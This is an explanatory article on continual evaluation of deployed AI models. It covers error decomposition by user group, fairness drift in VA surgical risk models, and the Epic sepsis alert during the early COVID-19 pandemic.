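# Continual evaluation of deployed AI models as their users change

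## What a test before release measures, and how users change afterwards

Continual evaluation is the practice of repeatedly testing a released AI model on newly collected data, so that developers or users can change the model or how it is used in response to the results. It supplements pre-deployment evaluation, in which developers test a model on cases they chose or collected before release. Hospitals use AI models to estimate patients' risks, and companies offer chatbots to answer the public's questions. In both settings, the people a model serves in its third year may differ from those whose cases were used in the pre-deployment test. They may be older, speak another language or have different problems.

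A user group is a set of people who share a trait, such as age, sex, race, language or illness, that may affect how well a model serves them. A model can pass its launch test and later serve one of these groups badly. Whether anyone notices depends on what the launch test measured and what somebody measures afterwards.

### What the score estimates

A test score is an average over a set of cases. The developer runs the model on each case, checks the output and reports the fraction that failed. Checking requires a label, which is the outcome or judgement used to decide whether the model was right. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, the label is whether the patient came back. A chatbot's labels usually come from a grader, a person or another model that judges whether an output is acceptable.

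In February 2026, *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguished two things that such a score can estimate. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed questions in the test, while "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST compared the two using data from 22 large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. On one set of science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they treat the test questions as a sample from that wider population.

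A test score estimates the error for a population similar to the test cases, which came from a particular mix of users at a particular date. If 5% of the cases came from people writing in a second language, the score estimates the error for a population where they make up 5% of use. Few people reading a headline score know the mix of users behind it.

### The error formula

Two quantities describe each group. Its group share, $s_g(t)$, is the fraction of all use that comes from group $g$ in period $t$. Its group error rate, $e_g(t)$, is the fraction of the group's cases in which the model fails by the stated measure. If the groups do not overlap and together cover all use, the overall error is

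$$E(t)=\sum_g s_g(t)\,e_g(t).$$

Between launch (period 0) and some later period 1, the overall error changes by

$$E(1)-E(0)=\underbrace{\sum_g \big[s_g(1)-s_g(0)\big]\,e_g(0)}_{\text{composition change}}+\underbrace{\sum_g s_g(1)\,\big[e_g(1)-e_g(0)\big]}_{\text{within-group change}}.$$

Composition change occurs when group shares change but the error rate within each group stays the same. Within-group change occurs when a group's error rate changes, whatever its share. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced a split of this kind in 1955, and economists later used it to explain pay gaps. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects this to AI models that perform differently on two datasets.

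Two invented cases show what the formula does.

| | Share at launch | Share later | Error at launch | Error later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, group A | 95% | 75% | 4% | 4% |
| Example 1, group B | 5% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| **Example 1, overall** | | | **4.8%** | **8%** |
| Example 2, group A | 95% | 95% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Example 2, group B | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| **Example 2, overall** | | | **5.25%** | **5.28%** |

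In Example 1, the overall error at launch is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%. When group B grows to a quarter of all use, the overall error becomes 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. The whole rise of 3.2 points is composition change, because each group's error rate stays the same while B's share of use grows. B's failures per 100,000 total uses rise from 1,000 to 5,000.

With two groups, composition change equals the change in B's share times the difference between the two error rates, here 0.20 × 16 points. If the two error rates were equal, a change in the mix of groups would not affect the average.

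Example 2 is worse for group B and much harder to see. B's error rate doubles, which adds 0.5 points to the overall error. A's small improvement offsets 0.475 points of that, because A is nineteen times as large. The overall error therefore rises by only 0.025 points, which most people would read as noise. The fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups on one performance measure, widens from 5 points to 15.5. Such a change over time is called fairness drift. In Example 1, the overall error rises by two thirds, but the fairness gap stays at 16 points.

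When shares and error rates both change, the split depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose A's error stays at 4% while B grows from 5% to 25% of use and B's error rises from 10% to 20%. Overall error rises from 4.3% to 8%. Changing the shares first, as the formula above does, attributes 1.2 points to composition change and 2.5 to within-group change. Changing the error rates first attributes 3.2 points to composition change and 0.5 to within-group change. Both are correct, so anyone who publishes such a split should state the order.

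The formula's result also depends on which measure of failure its user picked. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false positive rates differed by race, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard, calibration across groups, which means that predicted risks match observed frequencies in each group. A tool can meet one of these standards and fail the other on the same data. If a team switches measures between launch and a later check, it therefore cannot tell whether a different result comes from drift or from the new measure.

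### Why a group's error rate moves

A group's error rate is itself an average, over the things its members bring to the model:

$$e_g(t)=\sum_x p_t(x\mid g)\,r_t(x),$$

where $p_t(x\mid g)$ is how often group $g$ brings input $x$, and $r_t(x)$ is the model's chance of failing on it. The group may start to bring different inputs, which changes $p$. The other two causes change $r$.

Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. For example, health authorities changed the recommended COVID-19 vaccine dosage for males aged 12 to 17 after reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A chatbot that kept giving the old advice would have become wrong for that group, even though neither the chatbot nor the question had changed.

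The model can also change after release. Developers train released models further on data from their use, or connect them to new tools. An update that helps on average can hurt a group, and Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* They trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7%. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall score from 69.2 to 73.0, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but the retrained model scored only 41.8 in one subgroup that the retraining harmed. An update confined to the people and variables behind the original drop scored 66.4 in that subgroup, and also scored higher overall than retraining for everyone. The subgroup estimates are very uncertain (the interval around 41.8 runs from 24.6 to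 59.2), so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Singh and colleagues use a split similar to the one above, but their categories have different boundaries. Their "covariate shift" is any change in the inputs, so it includes both composition change and changes in each group's inputs. Their "outcome shift" is a change in how outcomes relate to inputs, which includes concept drift.

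They also found that a model can lose accuracy because hospitals extract data differently, a cause that neither term suggests. A model for predicting unplanned returns to hospital lost 6.1% of its accuracy on average when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, one that mainly serves poorer patients. In a subgroup with 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, it lost 15.4%. Part of the loss arose because the two hospitals extracted the number of emergency department visits differently. Once the researchers corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer produced a significant drop in any subgroup the test could find. The comparison was between two hospitals, not one hospital over time, but a hospital that changes its record system could cause the same problem in its own model overnight.

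### Three ways a launch test misses a failure

Sometimes a group's error rate is acceptable at launch and rises afterwards, as B's did in Example 2. If the cause is concept drift or a model update, no launch test could have found the failure, because it did not exist yet. Finding it requires a new test, on new cases with new labels.

Sometimes a model already fails a group of users at release, but the failure goes unmeasured because the test includes no cases from that group, or none of the kind its members bring. A better pre-release test would detect the failure, provided its designers can think of the missing cases.

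Sometimes a failure is already present at release and the test cases include it, but the average obscures it. In Example 1, the error rate at launch is 4.8% overall but 20% for group B. This problem is the easiest to fix because the developer already has the cases and only needs to report the score for each group, provided the test includes enough cases from the small group to give a stable rate.

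Reporting by group also makes the effect of composition change much easier to predict. A developer who knows the two rates in Example 1 can calculate the overall error for any future mix as 4% plus 16 percentage points times B's share. If B reached half of all use, the error would be 12%. The developer only needs to count who is using the model, without testing it again.

An overall error rate can hide differences between groups even when the test is repeated. In Example 2, a team that re-ran its evaluation every month but looked only at the overall rate would see it go from 5.25% to 5.28% and change nothing. Continual evaluation therefore needs error rates for each group as much as a launch test does.

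When a group starts to use the model in a new way, a failure that arose after launch is hard to distinguish from one that nobody measured. The model would have failed on those inputs on launch day too, but it is a bit unfair to blame the designers of the launch test for omitting a use that nobody had invented. Evaluators have to judge in each case whether the designers could have anticipated the use.

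The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. The report infers that some harms surface only during deployment. That seems too strong, because the researchers measured these errors by testing the models, and a developer could have done the same before release. The standard benchmarks missed the errors because they measured other things, so running them after release would not have helped.

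### The argument for testing after release

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for continuing to evaluate models after release. They were concerned with very large-scale harm, such as from AI-assisted cyberattacks, rather than the treatment of user groups. They argued that developers cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in a complex environment, where users may find new applications or new ways of prompting it, and that developers also update their models. They proposed "continuous deployment review", in which a developer keeps reassessing whether a deployment is safe and can adjust or end it at any time. They also recommended gradual release, so that exposure grows along with the evidence of safety.

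Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that current benchmarks, leaderboards and audits cannot give assurances about performance "for different user groups", and that monitoring after release must accompany testing before it. They draw on medicine, where drug trials cannot anticipate every side effect, especially in under-tested populations, so doctors, patients and manufacturers report adverse events to public databases. One database helped to reveal the myocarditis cases after COVID-19 vaccination. Another, for medical devices, contained failures that differed by race, and those findings informed new guidelines on who should take part in trials.

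These are good arguments for monitoring a product in use, but weaker arguments that products get worse. The vaccine did not change between trial and rollout, and its risk to teenage boys was there from the start but was found only through mass use. The device failures led to better trials before release. In both cases, the failures were already present but had not been measured. Updates, which Shevlane and colleagues raise, are the clearest reason here for a new test, since an update can create a failure that did not exist before.

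Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) have since reached a similar view in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They call tests before release valuable but inherently limited, because most of them happen in controlled settings, and conclude that repeated testing after release is necessary. They also acknowledge that it is hard. Labels from real use, which are needed to calculate a group's error rate, often come late or never. Developers also often have little idea whether the people using a system are children, doctors or office workers, so they cannot calculate each group's share.

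### The argument for testing earlier

Testing before release can find a problem before it harms anyone, whereas a failure that continual evaluation finds in real use has usually already happened to someone. Weidinger and colleagues themselves accept that finding risks early allows "more comprehensive and cheaper mitigations", which is why drug developers run staged trials and engineers fly new aircraft in simulation first.

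Repairs also get harder after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, fixing a deployed model disrupts the operations that depend on it, and current measures after release have limited effect. Vadlamani and colleagues, who want more auditing of deployed systems, acknowledge that corrections must come quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. A quick partial repair can improve results overall but harm a subgroup, as Singh and colleagues found in their insurance experiment. It can also work well, as the targeted update did, but only if someone has first identified the group the model is failing.

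The argument for testing earlier is mostly right for failures that were unmeasured or hidden in an average. A developer who can find a group's high error rate before launch has no good reason to let the group discover it. The argument does not apply to failures caused by concept drift or a later update, because there was nothing to find at launch. In the cases between these, it depends on whether the failure could have been foreseen, and people who design launch tests can foresee more if they know what went wrong last time. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends using what monitoring uncovers in one model to set the evaluation priorities for the next.

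## Surgical risk models in US veterans' hospitals, 2013 to 2023

Researchers need outcomes for the same kind of patient over many years to learn whether a model's error rates for particular groups change after launch. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for military veterans, has such records. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used them in *Emerging algorithmic bias* to follow three surgical risk models for ten years. The gaps between groups changed, but often not to the disadvantage of women or Black patients.

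The researchers built the models and ran them on past records, so no surgeon saw the predictions. They copied the structure of the American College of Surgeons' calculator, which gives surgeons and patients the estimated chances of complications before an operation. "Launch" here means the end of 2013, when the training data ends.

### Ten years of operations

The records cover 1,739,666 operations on 1,041,947 patients. Davis and colleagues split the 172,345 operations from 2013, using 70% to train three models, 10% to tune them and 20% for the launch test. Each model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One predicts death within 30 days of surgery, another an unplanned return to hospital, and the third pneumonia. The researchers left race and ethnicity out of the inputs. They used the models to score every operation from January 2014 to September 2023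 and calculated results for each quarter, separately for men and women and for Black and White patients.

The patients changed between 2013 and 2023. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%. Hospitals also recorded more illness. Renal failure appeared in 11.5% of cases in 2013 and 14.6% over the following decade, and high blood pressure with complications rose from 5.9% to 10.5%. Readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of cases, while deaths stayed near 1% and pneumonia near 2%, apart from anomalies in 2020.

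### What the measures count

Each model estimates a patient's risk of a complication, such as 6%. Counting its right and wrong answers requires a cut-off above which it flags a patient. Sensitivity is the fraction of patients with the complication whom the model flags, and specificity is the fraction of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Davis and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the highest average of sensitivity and specificity: 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. They kept these cut-offs for the whole decade.

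Accuracy is the fraction of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. If $\pi$ is the fraction who have the complication,

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\times\text{specificity}.$$

Because complications are rare, a model's accuracy nearly equals its specificity, the share of patients without the complication whom it correctly does not flag. For death, specificity has about 99% of the weight because about 99% of patients survived. Predicting that every patient would survive would be right 99% of the time, while the mortality model was right 77.6% of the time because it flagged many patients who lived. Fewer than four of every 100 patients it flagged died. A difference in accuracy between two groups therefore mostly reflects a difference in false alarms rather than in missed complications.

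Two other measures need no cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who has the complication than for one who does not. At launch, it was 0.877 for death, 0.760 for readmission and 0.851 for pneumonia. The integrated calibration index measures calibration as the average distance between the predicted risk and the frequency observed among patients with that prediction. The readmission model's index was 0.009, so its predicted risks were off by 0.9 percentage points on average.

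At launch, all three models were more accurate for women than for men, by 12.5 points for death, 9.6 for readmission and 9.0 for pneumonia. But two of them were less sensitive for women. Among patients who were later readmitted, the readmission model flagged about 14 fewer women than men per 100. Among those who developed pneumonia, the difference was 18 per 100. Both differences arose because the models applied one cut-off to groups with different risks. Women had fewer complications and received lower predictions, so the models raised fewer false alarms about them and missed more of their complications. The researchers found this failure in the launch test as soon as they split the results by sex.

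The growing share of women would by itself have raised the mortality model's overall accuracy by about half a point (a 3.9-point rise in their share multiplied by a 12.5-point difference in accuracy between women and men). The other two models would have gained a little less. Overall accuracy fell in all three, so the changing mix of men and women cannot explain the decline, and error rates within the groups must have risen.

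### How the maintenance procedure works

Davis and colleagues ran two versions of each model. They froze one as it stood in 2013 and maintained the other with a three-part procedure their group had developed earlier. It updates a model only when there is evidence that the model's calibration has worsened. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the group works, described the usual alternative as updating on a fixed schedule, which can be inefficient and sometimes makes a model worse.

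The first is a moving calibration curve, which estimates how predicted risks currently relate to real frequencies. In its simplest form, for a predicted risk $p$, the curve gives a corrected risk $q$ by

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A perfectly calibrated model has $a=0$ and $b=1$. Whenever a patient's outcome becomes known, an algorithm adjusts the curve slightly towards it, so recent patients count for more than old ones. The distance between $p$ and $q$ estimates the model's current calibration error.

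The second part is a drift detector called Adwin, short for adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. It keeps a window of recent errors and repeatedly splits them into older and newer ones. If the averages of the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, Adwin drops the older group. The window therefore grows while performance is steady and shrinks after a change. Davis and colleagues used a one-sided version that raises an alert only when errors increase. After an alert, the remaining window supplies the data for the repair.

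The third part is a statistical test that picks the smallest sufficient repair. The options were to keep the model as it was, change only $a$ (intercept correction), change both $a$ and $b$ (linear recalibration), or fit a more flexible curve. Davis's dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, had also included refitting the whole model, which the surgical study left out.

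The omission matters because an intercept correction or an ordinary linear recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk. Suppose the readmission model gives 12% to patients of whom only 9% return. An intercept correction that fixes this also lowers everyone else's predicted risk, so a patient now needs an original score of about 11.7% to reach the 8.8% cut-off. The correction therefore changes the number of right and wrong predictions just as raising the cut-off would. It can reduce false alarms while missing more complications, but it cannot make the model better at telling which women will fall ill.

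The procedure also pools all patients. Women have about one in eleven of the operations, so a calibration error that affects only women must be about eleven times as large as one that affects everyone to shift the pooled average by the same amount.

### What changed, by model and group

All three frozen models lost accuracy and calibration over the decade, and the readmission model declined the most. The procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice (in 2014 and 2018), the readmission model six times (twice in 2014, in 2017, in 2018 and twice in 2020) and the pneumonia model four times (in 2014, in 2016 and twice in 2020).

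Each model needed its first repair within a year of launch, though not necessarily because of rapid drift. When the pneumonia model was tested at launch, patients had only 92 cases for every 100 it predicted, and the confidence interval excluded perfect agreement. The 2014 repair may therefore have corrected an error that was there from the start.

| Model | Recalibrations | Accuracy gap, Black and White patients | Accuracy gap, women and men |
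|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | No drift reported | Widened; updating slowed the widening |
| Readmission | 6 | Stable, with or without updating | Widened; updating brought it back near its starting size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Widened; updating did not close it | Widened; updating had no detectable effect |

Racial differences in drift were clearest in the pneumonia model, where accuracy and specificity declined for both races but faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved results for both groups but did not remove the gap between them. Accuracy had started 1.3 points higher for Black patients, so the faster decline must have closed that gap and then opened one in the other direction. An auditor who compared only the size of the gap at two dates could have missed the reversal. In the readmission model, accuracy fell for both races and the gap stayed stable. Calibration gaps by race were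 generally stable in all three models, except for a rise in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission.

The accuracy gap between men and women widened in every frozen model. Since women began with the higher accuracy, men fell further behind, mainly through more false alarms. The article is inconsistent about how updating the pneumonia model affected this gap. According to its discussion section, updating eased some of the drift. The results section is the better guide, and it gives no evidence of an effect, with P-values of 0.73 to 0.75 for a difference between the frozen and updated versions.

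For readmission, the frozen model's sensitivity had risen over the years. Recalibration brought accuracy back up but cut sensitivity to below its launch level, so the updated model raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the patients who were readmitted. Whether this was an improvement depends on what a hospital does when the model flags a patient. If the hospital just makes a cheap follow-up call, most doctors would probably prefer more false alarms to more missed patients.

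### One decline, two opposite gaps

In the frozen pneumonia model, the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed over the decade while the accuracy gap widened. Davis and colleagues present this as a conflict between fairness measures, and conclude that a hospital should choose its measure to fit the use. The gaps moved in opposite directions because the model's performance deteriorated more for men on both measures, and it had started out slightly worse calibrated for women but more accurate for them.

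Neither gap by itself shows whether the model got better or worse for each group. Calibration had become "fairer" only because the model had become worse for men and no better for women. After the procedure recalibrated the model, men gained more than women, and the calibration gap returned to about its earlier size. The researchers attribute the larger gain to the data having ten times as many men as women. They count this as a case where updating worked against fairness. That is correct by their definition, but it would be odd to withhold a fix from men for that reason. A better criticism is that nobody looked for a fix that would also help women.

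Calibration matters more than the accuracy gaps for this tool, because the surgeons' calculator shows a percentage, with no cut-off to turn it into a yes or no, and a patient deciding whether to have an operation needs that percentage to be right. The accuracy gaps depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose for their study. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that measures dependent on a cut-off dominate fairness assessment of clinical prediction models. The surgical study's calibration results show little sign that Black patients or women fell behind in the frozen models.

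### Could the cut-off have produced the trends?

A fixed cut-off can widen a gap between groups even if no change has affected only one of them. The readmission model is the most likely example, because readmissions fell while the cut-off stayed at 8.8%.

The fall in readmissions has only a small direct effect. At launch, the model flagged about 36% of patients. If it had kept flagging that share, with the same sensitivity (the fraction of readmitted patients it flagged), the drop in readmissions from 9.3% to 7.3% would have lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. Some flags that were once correct would have become false alarms.

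Sensitivity rose even as accuracy fell, which is the pattern to expect when more patients cross a fixed cut-off. The records listed more illness over time, which would raise the predicted risks, while fewer patients came back. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, an earlier Vanderbilt thesis, also found that models predicted too much risk as event rates declined. In the surgical study, recalibration, which lowers the predictions, reversed both changes, as expected if this explanation is right.

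The same mechanism can widen a gap between the sexes even when everyone's predicted risk rises by the same amount. In an invented example, the model wrongly flags 34 of 100 men and 22 of 100 women who will not return to hospital. Another 10 men and 6 women are just below the cut-off; there are more men because their predicted risks are generally higher. If fuller records add one point to everyone's predicted risk and these patients cross the cut-off, specificity falls from 66% to 56% for men and from 78% to 72% for women. The gap grows from 12 points to 16.

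This could account for much of the widening by sex in all three models, since they all used the records of illness. Falling event rates could not explain it in all three, because the rates of death and pneumonia stayed roughly constant. The racial gap in the pneumonia model is harder to explain this way, because Black and White patients began with nearly equal specificity and a uniform shift would probably have affected them about equally. That gap is therefore the study's best candidate for a real change in how well a model worked for one group, though Davis and colleagues did not look for its cause. A trend in each group's AUC would help to separate the explanations, because AUC does not depend on a cut-off. The researchers calculated AUC, but the drift they describe between groups is in accuracy, specificity and calibration. Singh and colleagues' method, which separates changes in inputs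 from changes in outcomes within subgroups, could also help.

A second VA model uses a cut-off that moves with the patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines this model, which estimates whether veterans in primary care will die or enter hospital within 90 days. It covers more than five million people a year, and VA offices treat roughly the top tenth as high-risk, so the share of patients flagged cannot grow. Between the first and last year of the study, the share of all patients who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Accuracy was 89.9% in both years, but the share of flagged veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the last year had about 18,000 extra false positives. Fixing the flagged share removed one source of drift in accuracy but hid this decline in the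 reliability of the flags, which mattered more to the people using the list.

Kolla and colleagues also found no notable drift before the pandemic. The change in their data was abrupt, whereas Davis and colleagues fitted straight lines through a decade that includes 2020, which can make a single jump look like a gradual trend. Kolla and colleagues report no results by race or sex, so their study supports the finding that VA models drift but doesn't show whether the gaps between groups also change over time.

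### How far to trust the trends

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, and used a stricter P-value threshold of 0.01 to compensate in part. With about ten measures, three models and two pairs of groups, there are about 60 trends in gaps between groups for the frozen models, and fewer than one should fall below that threshold by chance. The article reports ten. Accuracy and specificity are nearly identical here, so these amount to about six distinct trends, which is still more than chance would explain if the quarters are independent. The quarters may not be independent, because a slow disturbance such as the pandemic makes neighbouring quarters resemble each other, and P-values are then smaller than they should be.

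A low P-value also does not show whether a change is large enough to matter to a patient. The article describes most of its trends with P-values and plotted curves, and its conclusion that updating returned the readmission gap to near its starting size is based partly on how the plots look.

The study had much less data on missed complications than on false alarms. An average of about 3,700 women had operations in each quarter after 2013. Almost all avoided the complication and so count towards specificity. But the death rate was below 1%, so sensitivity for death was measured on fewer than 40 women per quarter. In the launch test, the interval for the difference in sensitivity between the sexes ran from 22.5 points in men's favour to 21.5 in women's. The study was therefore far more likely to detect drift in false alarms than in missed deaths, regardless of which was worse.

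The researchers compared only Black and White patients because other groups became too small once divided by quarter. Native American and Alaskan Native patients had 11,396 operations after 2013, or about 290 per quarter, with perhaps three deaths each quarter. Even with well over a million operations overall, the national system could not check quarterly whether its mortality model was failing these patients. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how reliably clinical fairness audits work, warns that an audit can show no disparity because none exists, because the auditor examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same in each case. Pooling several years of data would give steadier estimates, but changes would be noticed years late.

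### Checking whether an update helped

Ceross and Zhu (2026) wrote the closest follow-up, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. They built on the finding that updates can widen or narrow gaps by studying how often an audit would reach the right conclusion about such changes. They used simulations with known answers rather than repeating the study on other patients. Their audits compared an updated model with a frozen one on the same new cases.

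Measuring the size of a gap between two groups while ignoring its direction makes a model with no gap appear to have one. When the groups have equal true rates, chance puts sometimes one ahead and sometimes the other, and these differences cancel over many audits only if their signs are kept. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the audit's estimate of the gap added by updating averages only about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the result look more precise but does not remove the error.

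The method an auditor uses to calculate uncertainty also affects the conclusions. In one setting, Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits with 1,250 cases per period and applied two standard methods to the same data. One method produced 78 correct firm conclusions and 3 wrong ones, while the other produced 376 correct and 43 wrong. In 13 of those 43, the auditor would have concluded that updating had reduced a gap when it had not. Most audits produced no firm conclusion with either method.

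The surgical study avoids the first problem because Davis and colleagues kept the direction of each gap. It does not meet the other conditions set by Ceross and Zhu, who require fresh cases that play no part in any decision to update. Davis and colleagues used one stream of operations both to trigger updates and to score the models. Their findings about how updating changed each gap are therefore less certain than their finding that gaps changed in the frozen models, which were never updated.

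### From past records to a model in use

An advantage of running the models on past records is that their predictions could not affect the outcomes. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, explain the problem with live tools. If a warning leads a surgeon to take precautions and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Updating the model on such records trains it to stop giving a useful warning. If doctors respond to warnings more often for one group than another, the distortion will differ between groups, and a monitoring team could mistake the effect of good care for fairness drift.

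The same paper describes a model in use at Vanderbilt's hospital that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. The team tracked how many patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The typical monthly figure was 19 in the model's first year, but it jumped to 136 in February 2021, almost entirely because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader range of patients. Among the original patients, the figure was still about 22. The team could detect the change from the overall figure, but they needed the separate figure for the original patients to see that the model had not deteriorated for them and that retraining it for their sake would have been a mistake.

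## A sepsis alert in US hospitals when the pandemic began

In spring 2020, the mix of patients in US hospitals changed within weeks, much faster than the mix of veterans in the surgical records. Many hospitals were using an AI model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, had released the model in 2018. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts.

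### Alerts before and after the first COVID-19 patients

The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 that estimates their percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the university's hospital set its alert threshold at 6, and many others used 5 or 6.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 to find out whether the nurses' experience was common. They applied the threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' calendars by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

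| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the patients least likely to trigger an alert were no longer there. Their absence can explain only part of the change, because even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts as before, or 14% of patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker new patients or from higher scores among patients similar to those already there.

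The weekly figures fit this account. In the first two weeks, patient numbers dropped and alerts rose by only 13%. Over the next three weeks, patient numbers barely changed and alerts rose by another 44%.

### Whether the extra alerts were wrong

Alert counts measure how much work the alerts created for nurses, but not how often the alerts were correct. If, for example, 15% of the original 953 alerts were correct, the published counts are consistent with that share falling to about 10% (if all 410 extra alerts were false) or rising to about 41% (if all 410 were correct). Wong and colleagues state that they did not evaluate accuracy.

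*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter published four months earlier, was more definite. It attributes the shutdown to "spurious alerting" and describes a change in the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, since a fever that pointed to a bacterial infection in January could point to COVID-19 in April. The letter gives no accuracy figures, although Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote it, chaired the committee that switched the model off and also worked on the alert count.

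An alert for a COVID-19 patient could be correct, because the virus itself can cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of hospital stays by infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Whether the model was wrong about such patients therefore depends on whether the label covers any sepsis or only bacterial sepsis. Either way, the alert might have been of little use, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections. Michigan's decision was reasonable even without accuracy figures, because nurses had no time to act on that many alerts.

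The choice of label matters outside a pandemic too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Depending on the definition, 2.9%, 1.2% or 2.0% of visits involved sepsis, and the AUC of the model's second version was 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85. Switching definitions between two tests would therefore be as misleading as switching measures.

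The original model also had problems before COVID-19. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The study's data came from 2018 and 2019, but the article attributes the result to the change in patients during the pandemic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the model's pooled AUC at 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Each hospital could have found this weakness by testing the model on its own patients before turning on the alerts, but finding the effect of a new disease required a test after release.

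### Late outcomes and outcomes changed by treatment

A hospital that wants to check accuracy during such a change has to wait for labels. Sepsis develops in hours but takes longer to confirm from records. One common definition requires a laboratory culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and evidence of organ damage, within windows that extend for days around the suspected infection. Other outcomes, such as death within 30 days, take longer. Michigan switched its alerts off less than 30 days after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, before the 30-day follow-up for that patient could be complete.

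Treatment can also make a correct warning look false, as with the surgical warnings that Davis, Walsh and Matheny described. Researchers call it performativity when a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis that included 18 studies in its mortality estimate, found that sepsis alerts in emergency departments were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. If the alerts caused that reduction, a check that used death as its label would count some life-saving alerts as false.

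In an invented example, a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups. In each group, 40 patients would go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, with only standard care. Doctors give early antibiotics to 80% of the flagged patients in group A but only 40% in group B, choosing without regard to who would go into shock. The antibiotics prevent three-quarters of the cases of shock among treated patients.

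| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Would go into shock under standard care | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, treated early | 32 | 16 |
| Shocks prevented | 24 | 12 |
| Shocks in the records | 16 | 28 |
| Alerts that look correct | 16% | 28% |

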